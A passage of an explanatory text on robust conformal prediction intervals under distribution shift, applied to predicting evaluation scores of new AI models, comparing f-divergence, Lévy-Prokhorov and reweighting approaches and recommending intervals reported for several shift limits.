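A limit of 0.10 is not extreme. If past errors are normally distributed around zero, a bias of about two-thirds of a standard deviation shifts the distribution of absolute errors by that much. An ordinary 90% interval would still contain the score about 83% of the time with that bias. The robust method gives an unbounded interval because it has to allow for the worst possible shift of that size, in which a tenth of all errors become arbitrarily large.

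*Robust Validation* (2020) limits the shift with other measures from the same family, called f-divergences, which depend on how much more or less likely each outcome becomes. It tested a limit of 0.01 in chi-squared divergence on nine data sets with artificial shifts. On five of them, ordinary conformal intervals fell short of their target coverage and the robust ones exceeded it on average. The limit was roughly the median size of the shifts in the experiment, which the researchers could measure because they had created the shifts.

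These measures work poorly when all errors grow by a similar amount. Suppose past errors were between 1 and 2 points and new ones are between 4 and 5. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, yet adding 3 points to q restores coverage. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that separates small changes in every error from changes of any size in a small share of errors. If the developer allows for 3 points and a share of 5%, a 90% interval uses the 95th percentile of past errors plus 3 points. This method suits a change of testing software, because the developer can rerun past models to measure how far scores move.

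*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) distinguishes a change in the mix of models from a change in the relation between description and score, and criticises methods that put one limit on both together. A developer who can estimate the new mix can correct for it with weights and then needs a limit only on the remaining change, so the intervals can be shorter.

All of these guarantees depend on the assumed limit. Gibbs and Candès point out that there are no data from which to estimate the size of a single shift between past data and one new case. A developer can measure how much errors changed between earlier generations of models and assume that the next change will be no larger, but that may be false in a new regime. In the record up to February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss improved only slowly, so a limit based on that record would have been too small for what followed. Barber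 and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case bears no resemblance to the past ones.

Publishing intervals for several limits is more informative than defending a single one. With 99 calibration errors, the developer can report the 90th, 95th and 98th smallest and state that they allow for shifts of 0, 0.05 and 0.08. A reader who expects a larger shift than the developer can use a wider interval, or conclude that the past errors do not help predict this model's error.
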